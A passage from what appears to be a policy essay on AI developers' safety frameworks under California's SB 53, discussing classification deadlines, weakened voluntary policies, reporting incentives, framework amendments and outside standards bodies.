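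Johnston's doubt affects only the first route. A dispute over the second would be about whether the models' strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating but promised a technical report after its review.

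OpenAI has since said, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it determined on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as its first Critical model. These statements show that the company will sometimes apply its most demanding rating to its own product, but they do not settle the July question, because OpenAI presented the evidence about Astra as separate from the breach.

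A model's classification determines which checks are due, so until somebody classifies the model, a regulator cannot say that the developer has missed a check that only Critical models need. The law could set a deadline for classification. After a serious incident, for instance, a developer might have 15 days to record whether the model had crossed a threshold and why. Officials could then tell if the developer had missed the deadline without judging the model's abilities themselves.

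### The incentive to promise less

Anthropic published a second safety document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It describes how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, protects its models' weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said this document would be its framework under the law, while the older Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

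Anthropic's stated reason was that the voluntary policy should describe best practice even where that exceeds or differs from the law. Gallagher is more critical, writing that the new document is much thinner and sorts risks into tiers without committing Anthropic to particular safeguards. It requires so little that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had complied.

OpenAI made the same division five months later. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices meet the new laws, and the document identifies it as the company's framework under SB 53. The new framework's middle tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, but it carries no specific duty to protect against misalignment. OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it will not deploy a model if the remaining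 risk is unacceptable.

The allegation that the Midas Project made about GPT-5.3-Codex would therefore be much harder to make about a similar model released now. Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's promises as legally binding in February and as voluntary in July. OpenAI published its new document between the two articles, which may explain the difference.

In February 2026 Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy. Version 3.0 dropped the central promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities was about the same promise. A model that crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while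 rivals kept building.

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, they wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors who pay for training runs costing billions of dollars will not tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns.

This evidence doesn't directly test what a duty to report lapses would do, because no such duty was in force. The separate compliance documents fit the theory that companies promise less when a promise becomes enforceable. They also fit the companies' own explanation, since the laws use their own definitions and thresholds, and a company may want to experiment in a voluntary policy without risking a fine each time. A second document reduces how much of a company's promises the state can enforce, but doesn't by itself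 reduce what the company promises.

The change to Anthropic's voluntary policy is even weaker evidence. Anthropic had already placed that policy outside its SB 53 framework, so it probably did not change the policy for fear of being fined for breaking it. Kaplan and Karnofsky both described what a developer loses by stopping work on a model, which is far more than it would lose by telling a regulator about a late test.

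A rough calculation suggests that the paperwork from a reporting duty would deter few developers from promising a useful safety test. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, a developer misses a tenth of its checks. At 50 hours per report and the NRC's rate of about $78 an hour, the paperwork would cost about $390 for each check promised (0.1 × 50 × $78).

Fines change the result. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of missing a promised check, and the state now discovers one lapse in ten and fines each the maximum of $1 million. The expected fine per promised check is then $10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × $1 million). If the company had to report every lapse and the state still fined each one, the expected fine would rise to $100,000. Most of the incentive to promise less would therefore come from the penalty. Waiving the fine for lapses reported on time would remove much of that incentive, although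 if the reports were public, a company might still promise less to protect its reputation.

### Erasing a lapse by amending the framework

Nuclear operators do not have to report a breach if the specifications were revised to allow it before anyone noticed it. The same exception would cause problems for AI, because when a developer amends its own framework, no independent body has decided that the old requirement was unnecessary.

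Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. It releases a model on 1 March without the test. On 20 March it amends the framework to require the test only for models trained from scratch, which excludes this one. On 15 April its compliance staff review the release and notice the missed test. Whether the developer must report it depends on how lawmakers word the exception.

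| Wording of the rule | Must the developer report? |
|---|---|
| The nuclear exception, with discovery dated from the compliance review | No, because the framework changed 26 days before the review |
| The nuclear exception, with discovery dated from when any employee knew | Yes, if the staff who released the model knew the test was missing |
| An exception only for amendments that an outside body has approved | Yes, unless the body approved this one before 15 April |
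| No exception, and the version in force at release applies | Yes |

Anthropic's late evaluation shows that the example is realistic. The longer interval that the company later adopted would have allowed the three-day delay. Even the nuclear exception would not have covered the delay, because Anthropic found it before changing the policy. If the review had come a few months after the change, the exception would have applied.

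A company can also change a rule by reinterpreting it, without amending the text. OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex explained what the framework's wording meant but did not change it. If lawmakers let a developer's later explanation determine what its promises mean, the developer would not need to amend them.

### Fixing the rule on release day

The simplest remedy is to judge each check by the version of the framework in force when the developer released the model. The developer would file every version with the regulator so that nobody could later dispute the text. This would stop a company from excusing a missed check by changing the framework after release, but not from weakening the framework the day before. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives the company 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and its reasons. A company with the same procedure could relax a test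 on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change and its reasons on 31 March.

A waiting period would help. An amendment that removes or loosens a check could apply only to models released at least 60 days after the company published the amendment, while stricter rules could apply at once. Some changes would be hard to classify as looser or stricter, as when Anthropic replaced its placeholder tests of autonomy with tests it considered more accurate. The regulator could approve such changes for use before the 60 days are up.

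Freezing the text would not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because both sides were reading the same version. Lawmakers could require unclear promises to be interpreted against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. Under that rule, OpenAI would have owed the safeguards or a report. But the rule would also reward companies for avoiding specific promises, because a promise of only "appropriate" safeguards gives a regulator little to interpret.

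### Minimum checks set by law

If the law required a minimum set of tests, developers could weaken their promises only so far. SB 53 does not set such a minimum. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as a foundational but limited regime centred on disclosure. With a minimum in place, a company could still drop promises that went beyond it, but skipping a required test would be a lapse whatever the company's framework said.

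The idea has some industry support. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including common testing, independent assessment and clear incident reporting. Anthropic has also asked for minimum federal transparency standards, provided they are flexible and do not prescribe particular technical methods.

Much would depend on how the law defines a missed check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. A missed check would be easier to define if the law named the test, the model version and the deadline, but only for dangers that testers know how to measure. A minimum test of long-range autonomy, for example, would have to rely on the same substitutes that OpenAI used.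 The law could still require safeguards whenever a company cannot rule the danger out, so that the company could not treat an uncertain result as a pass.

The institute also examines a plan to require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A check might then be missed because the government was short of staff. The developer would have done nothing wrong, but a report would still be useful, because repeated reports would show that the agency could not keep up.

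### Standards written by an outside body

Gallagher would prefer that someone other than the companies write the rules. She compares AI with financial accounting, where a specialist non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for American public companies and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark make a related proposal, in which the government would choose the outcomes and competing private bodies, licensed by the government, would work out how to achieve them.

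An outside body would address more of the problems than the other remedies. It could have ruled on what "in conjunction with" meant before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and decided whether an honesty limit covers coding models. A developer could not erase a lapse by changing a standard it did not control. If every company had to meet the same standard, a cautious one would also lose less ground to its rivals, which was the problem Kaplan described.

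No such body exists for AI, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they wanted to keep developers that put safety first from falling behind. The proposal leaves open how the thresholds would be enforced and what governments would do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

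Measurement would be difficult for an outside body too. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI also conceded in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it would be hard to make structured safety arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A standards body could begin with simpler requirements, such as which version to test and by what date, and add capability thresholds once it could measure them itself.
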